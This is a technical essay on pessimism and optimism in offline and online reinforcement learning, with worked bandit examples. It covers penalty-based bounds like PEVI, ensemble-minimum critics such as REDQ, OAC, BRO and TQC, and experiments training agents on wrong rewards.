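The simplest case is a bandit, a task with one state where the agent picks one of several actions, called arms, and receives a random reward. Suppose arm A has averaged a reward of 0.6 over 1,000 trials, and arm B has averaged 1.0 over two. A greedy agent picks the arm with the highest average, which is B. A pessimistic agent first subtracts 1/√n from each average, where n is the number of trials. Arm A then scores 0.6 − 0.03 = 0.57 and arm B scores 1.0 − 0.71 = 0.29, so this agent picks A.

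If every trial gives a reward of either 1 or 0, an arm that is rewarded only 30 per cent of the time has a 9 per cent chance of being rewarded on both of its two trials, so a single arm like that seldom misleads the greedy agent. With 20 of them, there is an 85 per cent chance that at least one has a perfect record, in which case the greedy agent picks an arm worth 0.3 instead of 0.6. The pessimistic agent gives each perfect record a score of 0.29 and still picks A.

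Suppose that every arm's true mean lies within a penalty bᵢ of its observed average. An agent that picks the arm with the highest lower bound (observed average minus penalty) then loses at most 2bᵢ compared with any arm i. This is because the chosen arm's true mean is at least its own lower bound, which is at least arm i's lower bound, which is at most 2bᵢ below arm i's true mean. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, trace this result to *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) and regard the special case where i is the best arm as folklore.

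In the example, the pessimistic agent loses at most 0.06 compared with A, however many other arms there are. A greedy agent loses at most arm i's penalty plus the penalty of the arm it picks, compared with arm i. If it picks B, its limit compared with A is 0.03 + 0.71 = 0.74, so a single barely tried arm can make the guarantee almost useless.

### The loss over many steps

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extend this argument to tasks with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1. Their method, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works backwards from the last step:

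1. For each state and action, it uses the data to estimate the reward plus the value of the next state.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ(s, a).
3. It limits the result to the range of possible returns, from 0 to the number of steps left.
4. The policy takes the action with the highest result, which becomes the state's value in the estimates for the step before.

To see where a learned policy π̂ loses reward compared with the best policy π*, let ι(s, a) be the correct target minus the estimate. It is positive when the estimate is too low. The loss is the sum of three terms:

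- **Overestimation along π̂'s path:** the expected sum of −ι over the states and actions that π̂ visits.
- **Underestimation along π*'s path:** the expected sum of ι over the states and actions that π* visits.
- **Optimisation error:** the amount by which the estimates favour π*'s actions over π̂'s, summed along π*'s path. It is zero or negative if π̂ always takes the action with the highest estimate.

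In the bandit, suppose A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.3. The greedy agent estimates A correctly but overestimates B by 0.7, so A's estimate minus B's is 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4. The sum is 0.7 + 0 − 0.4 = 0.3, which is what the agent loses by picking B.

The overestimation term is the problem because the policy tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated by chance. Jin and colleagues call this dependence of the policy on the estimation errors a spurious correlation.

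A penalty that covers the error removes it. Every estimate is then at or below its correct target, so the overestimation term can't be positive. In return, as in MOPO's theorem, the estimates along π*'s path may be too low by up to twice the penalty. This gives

loss ≤ 2 E[Γ(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ(s_H, a_H)], averaged over π*'s path.

The same steps work for any comparison policy in place of π*. MOPO's version instead adds up the uncertainty along the policy's path in the model. If a policy runs for 100 steps with an average penalty of 0.01, the agent scores at most 2 points lower than that policy, out of a possible 100, even if the data contain almost no information about other actions.

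### Coverage of one good policy

With pessimism, the data only have to cover one good policy well. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) distinguishes this single-policy coverage from all-policy coverage, where the data must represent every policy the agent might consider.

*On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) gives the best possible worst-case loss, up to constants, under two assumptions about what the data cover. If the data cover everything, the rate is √(H³/(n·d_m)), where n is the number of episodes and d_m is the smallest probability of any state and action in the data. An agent can reach this rate without pessimism, by optimising its estimates directly. If the data cover only the best policy, the rate is √(H³SC*/n), where S is the number of states and C* is the largest ratio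 of how often the best policy visits a state and action to how often that pair appears in the data.

With 10 steps, 50 states, four actions, 100,000 episodes and perfectly even coverage, d_m is 1/200 and the first formula gives 1.4. If one action appears in the data only once in a million times, the first formula gives 100, ten times the largest possible return. That action affects the second formula only if the best policy uses it. The second formula gives 1 if every state and action on the best policy's path appears in the data at least half as often as it does under that policy.

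PEVI still needs a valid penalty. Jin and colleagues construct one for tasks where rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. With one feature for each state-action pair, the penalty is β/√(n + 1), where n counts the visits to that pair, which is nearly the same form as the bandit penalty. If the data cover the best policy, quadrupling the number of episodes halves the bound on the loss. No method can improve on this bound in the worst case, except by factors that depend on d and H.

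Pessimism doesn't help if the data cover only poor policies. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high.

### What an ensemble's minimum does not guarantee

The theorem requires the penalty to cover the error at every state, action and step at once, with high probability. An ensemble's minimum does not ensure this, even if each critic's errors are normally distributed and average zero. If ten critics err independently, their minimum exceeds an action's true value only when all ten estimates are too high, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024. But among 1,000 actions with independent errors, the chance of at least one such failure is 62 per cent, and the actor searches for such actions. If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.9, the minimum is too high for any given action 31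 per cent of the time.

The linear assumption also ensures that the estimator can always represent the correct target, which is not guaranteed with neural networks. Jiang and Xie point out that, in reinforcement learning, including the true value function in the set of candidate functions is often not enough to learn it. A common further assumption, Bellman completeness, is that the set also contains the correct target for every candidate function.

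PEVI also finds the best action exactly and makes a single backward pass through the steps. An actor network may miss the best action, which adds optimisation error. Critics train repeatedly towards their own targets, and Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that shared pessimistic targets can then raise an estimate instead of lowering it. The theorem therefore supports lower confidence bounds in general, but its guarantee does not extend to SAC-N, EDAC or MOPO's practical penalty.

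How the penalty varies between situations can matter more than its size. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, study agents that must handle situations missing from their data. In a reaching task, for example, the best movement rotates with the target. If the data cover some directions better than others, pessimism lowers the values unevenly, and the value function loses this symmetry. They prove that a mildly pessimistic value function without the symmetry can generalise worse than an overly pessimistic one that keeps it. Their remedy is to train the policy to act consistently across rotated copies of the data, and experiments with IQL and CQL on a reaching task support it.

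### Why the worst case does not single out pessimism

Xiao and colleagues challenge the idea that pessimism is the optimal rule for offline learning. They study bandits where each arm's score is its average plus α/√n. A negative α makes the agent pessimistic, zero makes it greedy, and a positive α makes it optimistic.

A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a smaller worst-case loss, up to a constant factor. When the number of trials of each arm is fixed, every rule's worst-case loss is at least of order 1/√n_min, where n_min is the number of trials of the least-tried arm. Xiao and colleagues prove that all three kinds of rule achieve this rate up to a logarithmic factor, if |α| is not too large.

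This is because the barely tried arm can be either the best or the worst. In the example with A and B, the pessimistic agent loses 0.35 if B is really worth 0.95, while the greedy and optimistic agents lose 0.35 if B is really worth 0.25.

The rules differ on particular datasets. Suppose three arms are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, and each true mean lies within 1/√n of the observed average. The table shows the most each rule could lose, using bounds of the same form as Xiao and colleagues'. The largest possible loss is 0.7.

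| Trials of each arm | Pessimistic | Greedy | Optimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best arm 10,000, others 4 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Best arm 4, others 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Worst arm 10,000, others 4 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.12 |

The pessimistic agent does well if the data cover one good arm, whereas the optimistic agent needs plenty of data on every arm worse than some good arm, so that it can rule them all out.

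The pessimistic agent's condition is usually easier to meet. Suppose m of k arms, chosen at random, have abundant data and the others have one trial each. Pessimism then has a better bound than optimism with probability at least 1 − m!(k − m)!/k!. This minimum is 50 per cent for two arms with m = 1, and over 99 per cent for ten arms with m = 5. In simulations, the share of tasks where pessimism had the smallest loss also approached 100 per cent as the number of arms grew. In real datasets, however, the arms with abundant data are not chosen at random. A competent behaviour policy tries good arms more often, which favours pessimism, but it may also never try a better one.

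Xiao and colleagues also prove that no rule comes within a constant factor of the best possible loss on every task. A rule biased towards arm 1 does better when arm 1 is best and worse when arm 2 is, and no single rule can match both this rule and one biased towards arm 2. This matters less in practice, because the ratio between two losses can be enormous while both are negligible. With 100 trials of each arm, for example, the unbiased rule in their construction picks the wrong arm less than once in a trillion times.

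### The criterion that favours pessimism

Xiao and colleagues distinguish pessimistic, greedy and optimistic rules by dividing an agent's loss by the difficulty of estimating the best arm's value when the best arm is already known. By this measure, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the other two can do arbitrarily worse.

In the two-armed example, suppose the typical estimation error is 1/√n, which is 0.03 for A and 0.71 for B. If A is best, a greedy agent's loss of 0.35 is 11 times A's estimation error. If B is best, a pessimistic agent's loss of 0.35 is only half of B's estimation error. The criterion therefore penalizes the same loss more heavily when the data give a more precise estimate of the best arm's value.

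This also explains how Jin and colleagues can call pessimism optimal even though it has no advantage in the ordinary worst case. Their bound, too, measures the loss against the uncertainty along the best policy's path. The case for pessimism is strong if a designer expects the data to contain a good policy, or accepts that the agent will miss one the data do not reveal. It is weaker if the designer mainly wants to find a good policy that the data do not reveal.

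### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

The guarantees above assume that the recorded rewards are correct. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. They trained about 16,000 agents using five offline algorithms.

The table shows average scores over ten seeds for ATAC, which uses adversarial training to be pessimistic. The scores always measure the true reward. Hopper's true reward is higher for staying upright and moving forwards, so the negated reward penalises both.

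| Hopper dataset | Imitation | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 3.6 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

On the medium data, agents trained on wrong rewards scored at least as well as agents trained on the true reward and far better than imitation. Before training on wrong rewards, Li and colleagues removed the transitions in which the robot falls, so the fairest comparison is with the fourth column. On the random data, removing those transitions was enough to raise the score with the true reward from 5.6 to 18.8.

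The true reward also influenced the agents trained on wrong rewards, because Li and colleagues chose the degree of pessimism for each dataset and type of reward that gave the best true score in test runs. The results therefore show what a well-chosen degree of pessimism can achieve without correct reward labels, but a designer without access to the true reward could not choose it this way.

### How pessimism and the data replace the reward

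Pessimism and a bias in the data together produce this behaviour. Pessimism gives low values to paths that leave the data, so the agent prefers paths it can follow within the data for a long time. Li and colleagues call this preference the survival instinct. The bias arises because a Hopper recording ends when the robot falls, so the longest recordings are mostly those in which it hopped well.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and the pessimistic value of leaving the data is −100. One action leads to recordings that end in a fall after 20 steps, and another leads to recordings that continue for 1,000 steps. With zero rewards, the first action is worth −100 × 0.99²⁰ ≈ −82 and the second almost 0. With a negated reward of −0.5 at every step, they are worth about −91 and −50. The agent stays upright under either reward. If the value of leaving the data were −20 instead, the actions would be worth about −25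 and −50 under the negated reward, and the agent would choose the fall.

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent approximately maximises the reward it receives, subject to the constraint that it stays within the data. This is because such an agent does well under every reward function that agrees with the recorded rewards, including one that adds a large penalty outside the data. In a small grid world, PEVI reached the goal with all three kinds of wrong reward, while imitation failed. The proofs also cover theoretical versions of MOPO and MOReL, but the experiments include neither of these nor any method with a large ensemble of critics.

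The effect weakens when there are many ways to stay within the data. On hopper-medium-replay, ATAC with negated rewards stayed upright for 910 of 1,000 steps on average, compared with 197 in the data, but it scored only 48.1 because it had learned to avoid falling without learning to move fast. HalfCheetah recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length does not indicate their quality. On halfcheetah-medium, CQL scored 57.2 with the true reward and about 43 with each wrong one.

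On walker2d-medium, CQL's score dropped from 81.4 to between 1.2 and 14.5 with wrong rewards, but it also dropped to 2.1 with the true reward once the falls were missing. The failure with wrong rewards is therefore not evidence that CQL needs correct rewards.

### Safety and insensitivity to the objective

If the data contain only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, the survival instinct keeps the agent safe without any explicit safety rule. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 simulated tasks by deleting every transition that carried a safety cost and training ATAC on the rest. Its average cost over three seeds stayed within the limit on nine tasks, including one where it equalled the limit. The best specialised safe-learning method for each task stayed within the limit on seven.

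The same constraint makes the agent hard to redirect. If a designer negates the reward to get the opposite behaviour, a robot trained on hopper-medium still hops forwards. That dataset is therefore a poor test of whether an algorithm can pursue an objective. SAC-N with 500 critics scores 100.3 on it, only about 6 points more than ATAC achieved with no reward information in its training data. Li and colleagues recommend that researchers also train with wrong rewards, to find out how much of a score comes from the data alone.

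More varied data would let the agent respond more to the reward, which helps if the reward is correct but hurts if it is wrong. The data can also be biased against the designer's aims, and then even correct rewards may not produce the right behaviour. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning can reproduce gender or racial biases in its data, and that relabelling the data with a different reward may not easily correct them.

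## When the minimum slows exploration in online learning

In online learning, the agent collects its own data by following its policy. If an action's minimum is low, the agent may never try it, so the estimate can stay low.

### How a low estimate goes untested

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between action A, with a reward of 50, and action B, with a reward of 60. Two critics estimate A at 49 and 51, and B at 36 and 70. Each time the agent takes an action, both estimates for that action move halfway towards its reward. The table compares an agent that picks the action with the higher minimum estimate to one that picks the action with the higher maximum estimate.

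| Round | Minimum for A | Minimum for B | Choice | Maximum for A | Maximum for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 36 | A | 51 | 70 | B |
| 2 | 49.5 | 36 | A | 51 | 65 | B |
| 3 | 49.75 | 36 | A | 51 | 62.5 | B |

The pessimistic agent takes A in every round and loses 10 points each time. Its estimates for A become more accurate, but its critics' estimates for B stay 34 points apart. The optimistic agent takes B immediately, and its estimates for B approach 60. After two trials the lower estimate is 54, so even an agent using the minimum would then choose B.

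If B is really worth 30, the optimistic agent loses 20 points the first time it tries B. The estimates for B then fall to 33 and 50, and the agent switches to A. The pessimistic agent loses the same amount in two rounds when B is the better action.

Real agents rarely get stuck this completely. TD3 and SAC add randomness to their actions, so they sometimes take an action with a low estimate. Critics also share weights across actions, so data on A can change the estimate for B. But if B requires large changes to several motor torques at once, small random variations around A will seldom produce it.

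### Pessimistic underexploration with continuous actions

Ciosek, Loftin and colleagues (2019), in *Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic*, named this problem "pessimistic underexploration". In SAC, the actor outputs a bell-shaped distribution over actions, with a mean and a spread, and the problem develops as follows:

1. The distribution starts out broad. The minimum of the two critics has a peak at some action that is not really the best.
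2. The actor's mean moves towards the peak.
3. At the peak, a step in any direction lowers the score, so training also narrows the distribution.
4. The agent now samples almost only actions near the peak. To find out that the peak is false, it would have to sample actions further away.

SAC's entropy bonus keeps the policy's action distribution from collapsing to a single action, but it doesn't direct the agent towards uncertain actions. The distribution is also symmetric, so about half the samples fall on the side that the policy has just moved away from, where the agent already has data.

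As evidence, Ciosek and colleagues plotted the actor's distribution and the minimum of the critics in six randomly chosen states from SAC's training on Ant. In one state, the actor's distribution was concentrated at a peak in the critics' minimum. The plots don't show the true values, so they can't establish that this peak was false.

### Exploring by an upper bound

Optimistic actor-critic (OAC) uses a lower bound for learning and an upper bound for choosing which actions to try. With two critics, let μ be the mean of their estimates and σ half the absolute difference between them. The minimum is then μ − σ, and the maximum is μ + σ.

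The critics train towards the minimum, as in SAC. A separate exploration policy has the same spread as the trained policy but a different mean:

μ_E = μ_T + √(2δ) Σg / √(gᵀΣg)

Here μ_T and Σ are the mean and covariance of the trained policy's actions, g is the gradient of the upper bound μ + βσ at μ_T, and δ limits how much the exploration policy may differ from the trained one. For a single motor, the formula moves the mean by √(2δ) standard deviations in the direction that raises the upper bound. The tuned value of √(2δ) was 6.86, so the agent mostly tried actions that the trained policy would almost never produce.

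The tuned OAC agent explored optimistically, with μ + 4.66σ, and trained its actor pessimistically, on μ − 3.65σ. If two critics value an action at 70 and 40, their mean μ is 55 and their standard deviation σ is 15. OAC would then value the action at about 125 for exploration, 40 in the critics' targets and 0 in the actor's training. The exploration policy affects the critics only through the data it collects, so its high values never enter their targets.

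With four training steps per iteration on Humanoid, OAC's return was about 10 per cent higher than SAC's (5,033 ± 147 against 4,586 ± 117, with 90 per cent confidence intervals). Ciosek and colleagues had not tuned OAC's settings on Humanoid, but the two methods updated their target networks at slightly different rates, which may explain part of the gap. OAC's advantage was smaller on Ant, and the two methods did equally well on Walker2d. Results on HalfCheetah varied too much to rank them.

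An ablation isolated the effect of optimism by keeping the shifted exploration policy but making it follow the lower bound. This lowered the return on Humanoid, the hardest of the five tasks, and changed little or nothing on the other four. Optimism about uncertain actions therefore clearly helped only on Humanoid.

### Small actors and the minimum of two critics

Mastikhina, Sreenivas and Castro (2025) encountered the same problem in *Optimistic critics can empower small actors*, which studies small actors trained with large critics. Only the actor runs on a deployed robot, so shrinking it would save computation. They cut each of the actor's two hidden layers from 256 units to 128, 32 or 8, which left 32, 5 or 1 per cent of its weights, and kept SAC's critics unchanged. They ran each setting with ten random seeds on simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control suite. Returns fell in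 every task as the actor shrank.

Two experiments suggest that small actors do worse partly because they collect worse data, in addition to any difficulty a tiny network has in representing a good policy. In the first, a full-sized actor trained on data that smaller actors had collected, and the full-sized actor did worse the smaller the collecting actor was. In the second, the smallest actor spent part of its training on data from the full-sized actor, and its returns generally improved in the tasks where shrinking the actor had hurt most.

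Agents with smaller actors also had lower value estimates and less random policies. Mastikhina and colleagues call the lower estimates underestimation, but they compared these estimates with the full-sized agent's, not with the returns the small actors earned. A worse policy has lower true values, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the critics were too pessimistic.

Mastikhina and colleagues provided better evidence by replacing the minimum of the two critics with their mean or maximum, both in the targets and in the actor's training. This often raised the small actors' returns substantially. On hopper-hop, where a one-legged robot must hop forwards, it sometimes raised them above those of the full-sized agent that used the minimum. The effect was weaker in agents that learned from camera images, even with 20 seeds for the smaller actors. Taking the mean also helped full-sized actors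 that received only a third of their usual inputs.

Even so, low estimates can't be the whole explanation. The experimenters also tried five standard ways of regularising the critics, which means constraining them so that they don't fit the data with extreme weights or outputs. Several of these raised the value estimates of the agent with the smallest actor but did little to improve its returns. Raising the estimates is not enough if the actor's preferences among actions stay the same. Replacing the minimum changes those preferences directly because it removes the penalty on actions the critics disagree about.

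### Regularised critics as a substitute for the minimum

The minimum limits overestimation, so dropping it is safe only if something else also limits overestimation, and in standard networks nothing else may. *Bigger, Regularized, Optimistic* (Nauman, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2024) introduced BRO, a method that relies on regularisation. Its critics have about 5 million parameters, roughly seven times as many as SAC's usually have. Layer normalisation rescales the signals inside the network, weight decay keeps the weights small, and the agent periodically resets its networks to random weights while keeping its stored experience. BRO uses the mean of two critics for both the targets and the actor, and it explores with a separate, optimistic policy.

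On 40 tasks with ten seeds each, BRO reached more than 80 per cent of the maximum performance on 33 tasks within a million steps. The best earlier method without a dynamics model did so on 18. Nauman and colleagues also changed one component at a time on ten of the tasks. Restoring the minimum was one of the three changes that reduced performance most, along with shrinking the critic to a standard size and making one update per step instead of ten. Removing the optimistic exploration policy reduced performance by about 10 per cent.

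The next table shows how much the mean depends on regularisation. All three agents use the mean of two critics, and the results come from tasks in which a simulated dog must stand, walk or run.

| Critic network | Final return | Average Q-value during training |
|---|---|---|
| BRO's network, with layer normalisation | 763.5 | 58 |
| Network with spectral normalisation | 73.5 | 154 |
| Standard network | 167 | 120,000 |

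The reward in these tasks is at most 1 per step, so with γ = 0.99 the discounted return can't exceed 100, ignoring SAC's bonus for randomness. Without the minimum, the standard network's value estimates became impossibly high. Nauman and colleagues' table doesn't include results for the same networks with the minimum, so we can't tell from it how much of the failure the minimum would have prevented.

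In BRO's experiments, dropping the minimum and exploring optimistically helped most early in training and with smaller critics. Regularisation, rather than size, seems to have made it safe to use the critics' mean instead of their minimum, while size improved performance for other reasons.

A broader comparison earlier the same year reached a similar result. In *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic*, Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) combined four ways of handling overestimation, four ways of regularising the network and four ways of keeping it able to learn, with doing nothing as one of the four options in each group. They trained the resulting 64 agents on 14 tasks with ten seeds each. Agents with one of the general-purpose safeguards usually did worse when they also used a pessimistic target.

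The best way to regularise the network depended on the tasks. Layer normalisation was essential for the dog tasks but did very poorly on MetaWorld, where a robot arm handles objects. Spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, worked better there. On hopper-hop, no added regularisation made up for the harm done by the minimum. Overestimation was still harmful in this comparison, and returns were lower where it was higher, but the minimum limited it less effectively than regularising the network did.

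More recent work confirms only part of this. Mastikhina and colleagues found that the mean can beat the minimum even with standard critics and no added regularisation. But in 2026, a rule more pessimistic than the minimum outperformed both TD3 and SAC on a different set of tasks.

### The minimum over a random pair of critics

Between the mean and the minimum of a whole ensemble lie rules that keep some of the pessimism. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, train N = 10 critics but draw only M = 2 of them at random for each update. Their method, REDQ, uses the target

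y = r + γ[min Qᵢ(s′, a′) − α log π(a′|s′)], with the minimum over the two critics drawn.

All ten critics train towards this target. The actor maximises their average, so disagreement among the critics lowers the targets but does not directly steer the actor away from uncertain actions.

Suppose four critics value an action at 40, 50, 54 and 56. Their minimum is 40 and their mean is 50. The six pairs have minima of 40, 40, 40, 50, 50 and 54, which average 45.7. Since the smaller of two numbers is their average minus half their difference, REDQ's average target uses the ensemble's mean minus half the average difference between the two critics in a pair.

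Chen and colleagues prove that, for independent errors that average zero, the expected bias depends on the number of critics sampled (M) but not on the ensemble size (N). A random pair from an ensemble of ten then has the same distribution of errors as a pair from an ensemble of two. Adding critics therefore reduces random variation without making the targets more pessimistic. In SAC-N and Maxmin Q-learning, which take the minimum over the whole ensemble, adding critics reduces variation but also makes the targets more pessimistic. Chen and colleagues report that Maxmin did not work well online with a large ensemble on their simulated locomotion tasks.

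REDQ makes 20 updates per environment step, whereas SAC makes one. On Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, with five runs each, REDQ learned much faster than SAC. Halfway through training, it also performed 1.4 times as well as MBPO, the model-based method that MOPO builds on, and at the end it performed 1.1 times as well.

Chen and colleagues tested whether the minimum mattered by comparing REDQ with an agent that averaged all the critics in its targets and with SAC at 20 updates per step. Both learned more slowly than REDQ. REDQ's values were slightly too low throughout most of training, but by nearly the same amount across states and actions, so the ranking of actions stayed largely intact. The other agents' errors varied much more. This result favours a mild form of the minimum, but REDQ's networks were small and had none of BRO's regularisation.

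### Dropping the highest quantiles

Truncated quantile critics (TQC), which Kuznetsov and others introduced in 2020, apply pessimism to the distribution of returns. Each critic predicts several quantiles, which are points that divide the possible returns into equally likely parts. The algorithm pools the quantiles of all the critics, sorts them and discards a fixed number from the top. If z₁ ≤ z₂ ≤ … are the sorted values and K of them remain, the critics train towards the distribution made up of

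r + γ[zᵢ − α log π(a′|s′)] for i = 1, …, K.

The designer can adjust pessimism in small steps by changing how many quantiles the algorithm drops. But the rule also penalises randomness in the return, even when the critics agree. Suppose two critics both estimate that an action's return has quantiles of 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70. Each critic's mean is 50, so the minimum of the two means is also 50. Dropping the top two of the ten pooled values removes both 70s and lowers the estimate to 45. If the critics agreed on a deterministic return, all the quantiles would be equal and dropping some would not change the estimate.

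Werge, Wu and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) that a fixed truncation, like a fixed minimum, can lead to pessimistic underexploration. The number of dropped quantiles stays the same throughout training, even though the critics' errors change as data accumulate.

### Letting the degree of pessimism change

Several methods adjust the degree of pessimism during training. Tactical Optimism and Pessimism (TOP) (Moskovitz et al., 2021) values an action at μ − βσ. With two critics, β = 1 gives the minimum, β = 0 the mean and β = −1 the maximum. As Nauman and colleagues describe it, TOP treats the choice of β as a bandit problem and learns which values from a short list bring the highest episode rewards.

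In the comparison of 64 agents, TOP, unlike the other pessimistic rules, worked well on the DeepMind Control tasks. Generalized Pessimism Learning, which sets β from an estimate of the critics' error, was the least robust rule on both sets of tasks. TOP may have done better because it adjusts β according to rewards actually received, so it can respond to an error that all the critics share. However, TOP can choose β only from a fixed list, and it applies the same β to every state.

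The designer can also set the actor's pessimism separately from the critics'. *Improving Actor-Critic Training with Steerable Action-Value Approximation Errors* (2024) does this in a method called USAC, which balances overestimation in the critics against too little exploration by the actor. Its settings require extensive tuning in advance, according to Werge and colleagues, whose own method, adaptive ensemble aggregation (AEA), learns them during training. AEA uses

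- μ̄ + κ̄d̄ in the critics' targets, and
- μ + κd in the actor's training,

where d is the average absolute difference between pairs of critics, and the bars mark quantities from the target networks. A negative κ is pessimistic and a positive one optimistic. REDQ's average target corresponds to κ̄ = −0.5.

AEA compares the targets with the actor's value estimates on each batch. It raises κ̄ if most targets are lower than the estimates and lowers κ̄ if most are higher. It adjusts κ to bring the actor's estimates closer to the targets. In experiments, κ̄ soon became negative, while κ stayed near or above zero. The learned settings thus resemble OAC's division between pessimistic learning and optimistic exploration, although OAC's actor trains on a very pessimistic bound.

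Werge and colleagues report that AEA outperformed REDQ on most of 14 continuous control tasks, but their convergence proof gives little support to the settings one would want in practice. For ten critics and γ = 0.99, the proof requires κ̄ to stay within about 0.009 of zero, which excludes REDQ's −0.5. AEA also compares estimates with one another, so it cannot directly detect an error they all share.

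Soffair and Katz (2026), in *Reducing Overestimation by Measuring Critic Disagreement in Multi-Critics Architectures*, go in the opposite direction. Their target is

y = r + γ[min Qᵢ(s′, a′) − α × std Qᵢ(s′, a′)],

where α now sets the weight on the critics' standard deviation. For the four critics in the REDQ example, α = 0.2 gives a value of 38.8, below the minimum of 40. The penalty adapts to the amount of disagreement, but it always makes the target at least as pessimistic as the minimum.

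On six locomotion tasks with five seeds each, this setting raised average returns by 18.5 per cent over TD3 and 18.8 per cent over SAC. The figures average the best scores from each run, which favours methods whose performance fluctuates, and α = 0.2 was the best of four values tested. The algorithm also differs from TD3 and SAC by training the actor with feedback from all the critics, such as their average. SAC's actor uses the minimum, so this change may make the choice of actions less pessimistic than in SAC. The results therefore don't show that an online agent should be more pessimistic overall.

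The choice of tasks may also matter. In the Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid tasks that Soffair and Katz used, a fall ends the episode, so an agent that tries an overestimated action can lose all its later rewards. Episodes in the DeepMind Control suite generally run for a fixed time, so an agent that makes a mistake can keep collecting data.

### How soon new data can correct an error

An online agent can correct an overestimate only after it has tried the action, and it may make many updates before then. In the earlier example of two equal actions, the value is too high by about 5 points after one update and about 90 points after 20. Slowly changing target networks reduce this growth, but the number of updates per step still determines how far an error can spread before new data arrive. Werge and colleagues make the same point about methods that reuse each transition many times.

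This helps explain why REDQ, with 20 updates per step, did better with a mild minimum than with an average. BRO makes 10 updates per step and does better with the average, so frequent updates don't always require a minimum if regularisation keeps the errors small. Offline training is the extreme case, with perhaps a million updates and no new data.

Sparse rewards make pessimism more harmful for a different reason. When a walking agent receives a reward at every time step, a slightly faster stride earns more immediately, so the agent can improve its gait through small random variations. If the only reward lies ten unfamiliar steps away, and the agent takes each of them by chance half the time, it will reach the reward in about one episode in a thousand. Until then, its data contain nothing that could raise the low estimates along the route. The evidence for this argument is limited. Nauman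 and colleagues included tasks with sparse rewards, but they averaged their results for the minimum over ten tasks and did not separate the effect of sparsity from other differences between the tasks.

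## When the best action is missing from the data

During offline training, however long it lasts, the agent cannot try an action that is missing from the data, so it cannot correct the penalty on that action by trial. If the best action is missing, the agent can discover it only after deployment, by trying it or by asking someone who knows it.

### An arm that nobody has tried

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* isolates the problem in a two-armed bandit where each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 half the time. The dataset contains 1,000 pulls of arm 0 and none of arm 1. The reward models in an ensemble trained on this data make similar predictions for arm 0 but disagree roughly ten times as much on arm 1.

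A conservative agent subtracts λ times the ensemble's standard deviation from each arm's average predicted reward. Suppose the average predictions are 0.5 for arm 0 and 0.6 for arm 1, with standard deviations of 0.03 and 0.3. The agent picks arm 0 whenever λ exceeds 0.37. Taking the minimum over the ensemble would usually lead to the same choice, because a single low prediction for arm 1 is enough to rule it out. None of these numbers depends on arm 1's true reward, so the agent gets 0.5 per pull even if arm 1 would give a reward every time.

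The Bayesian alternative treats the ensemble members as equally likely candidates for the truth and maximises the average return across them. Its policy has a memory, so each choice can depend on earlier pulls and their rewards. Each simulated training episode uses one ensemble member for all 100 pulls, so the agent can learn to pull arm 1 a few times to find out which arm is better.

The trial is worthwhile because the policy can remember its results. Suppose arm 1's payoff rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A policy that must choose one arm in advance earns 0.5 per pull on average, whichever arm it picks. A policy that tries arm 1 ten times, and stays with it if at least five of those pulls pay, earns about 0.60.

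The experimenters tested their agents at five payoff rates for arm 1. For each rate, the table shows the calculated earnings per pull for the simple ten-trial rule, not the trained agent's measured returns.

| Arm 1's payoff rate | Always arm 0 | Ten trials of arm 1, then commit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 |

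The trained agents showed the same pattern over 20 test episodes at each rate. The Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the conservative one when arm 1 was the worse arm, and clearly better when arm 1 was the better arm.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely the untried arm is to be good. If arm 1 gives a reward either 99 per cent or 1 per cent of the time, the ten trials are worthwhile when the chance of the good case exceeds one in eleven. The ensemble can't reliably estimate that chance because it has no data on arm 1. In real data, an action may be missing because the people who made the recordings knew it was bad. For example, hospital records contain few lethal doses because doctors avoid giving them.

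Applying the minimum to whole policies instead of separate actions wouldn't make a pessimistic agent try arm 1, because the ten-trial rule earns only 0.45 in the worst case and always choosing arm 0 earns 0.5. Trying a new arm lowers reward in every model where that arm is worse, so an agent that considers only the worst model has no reason to try it.

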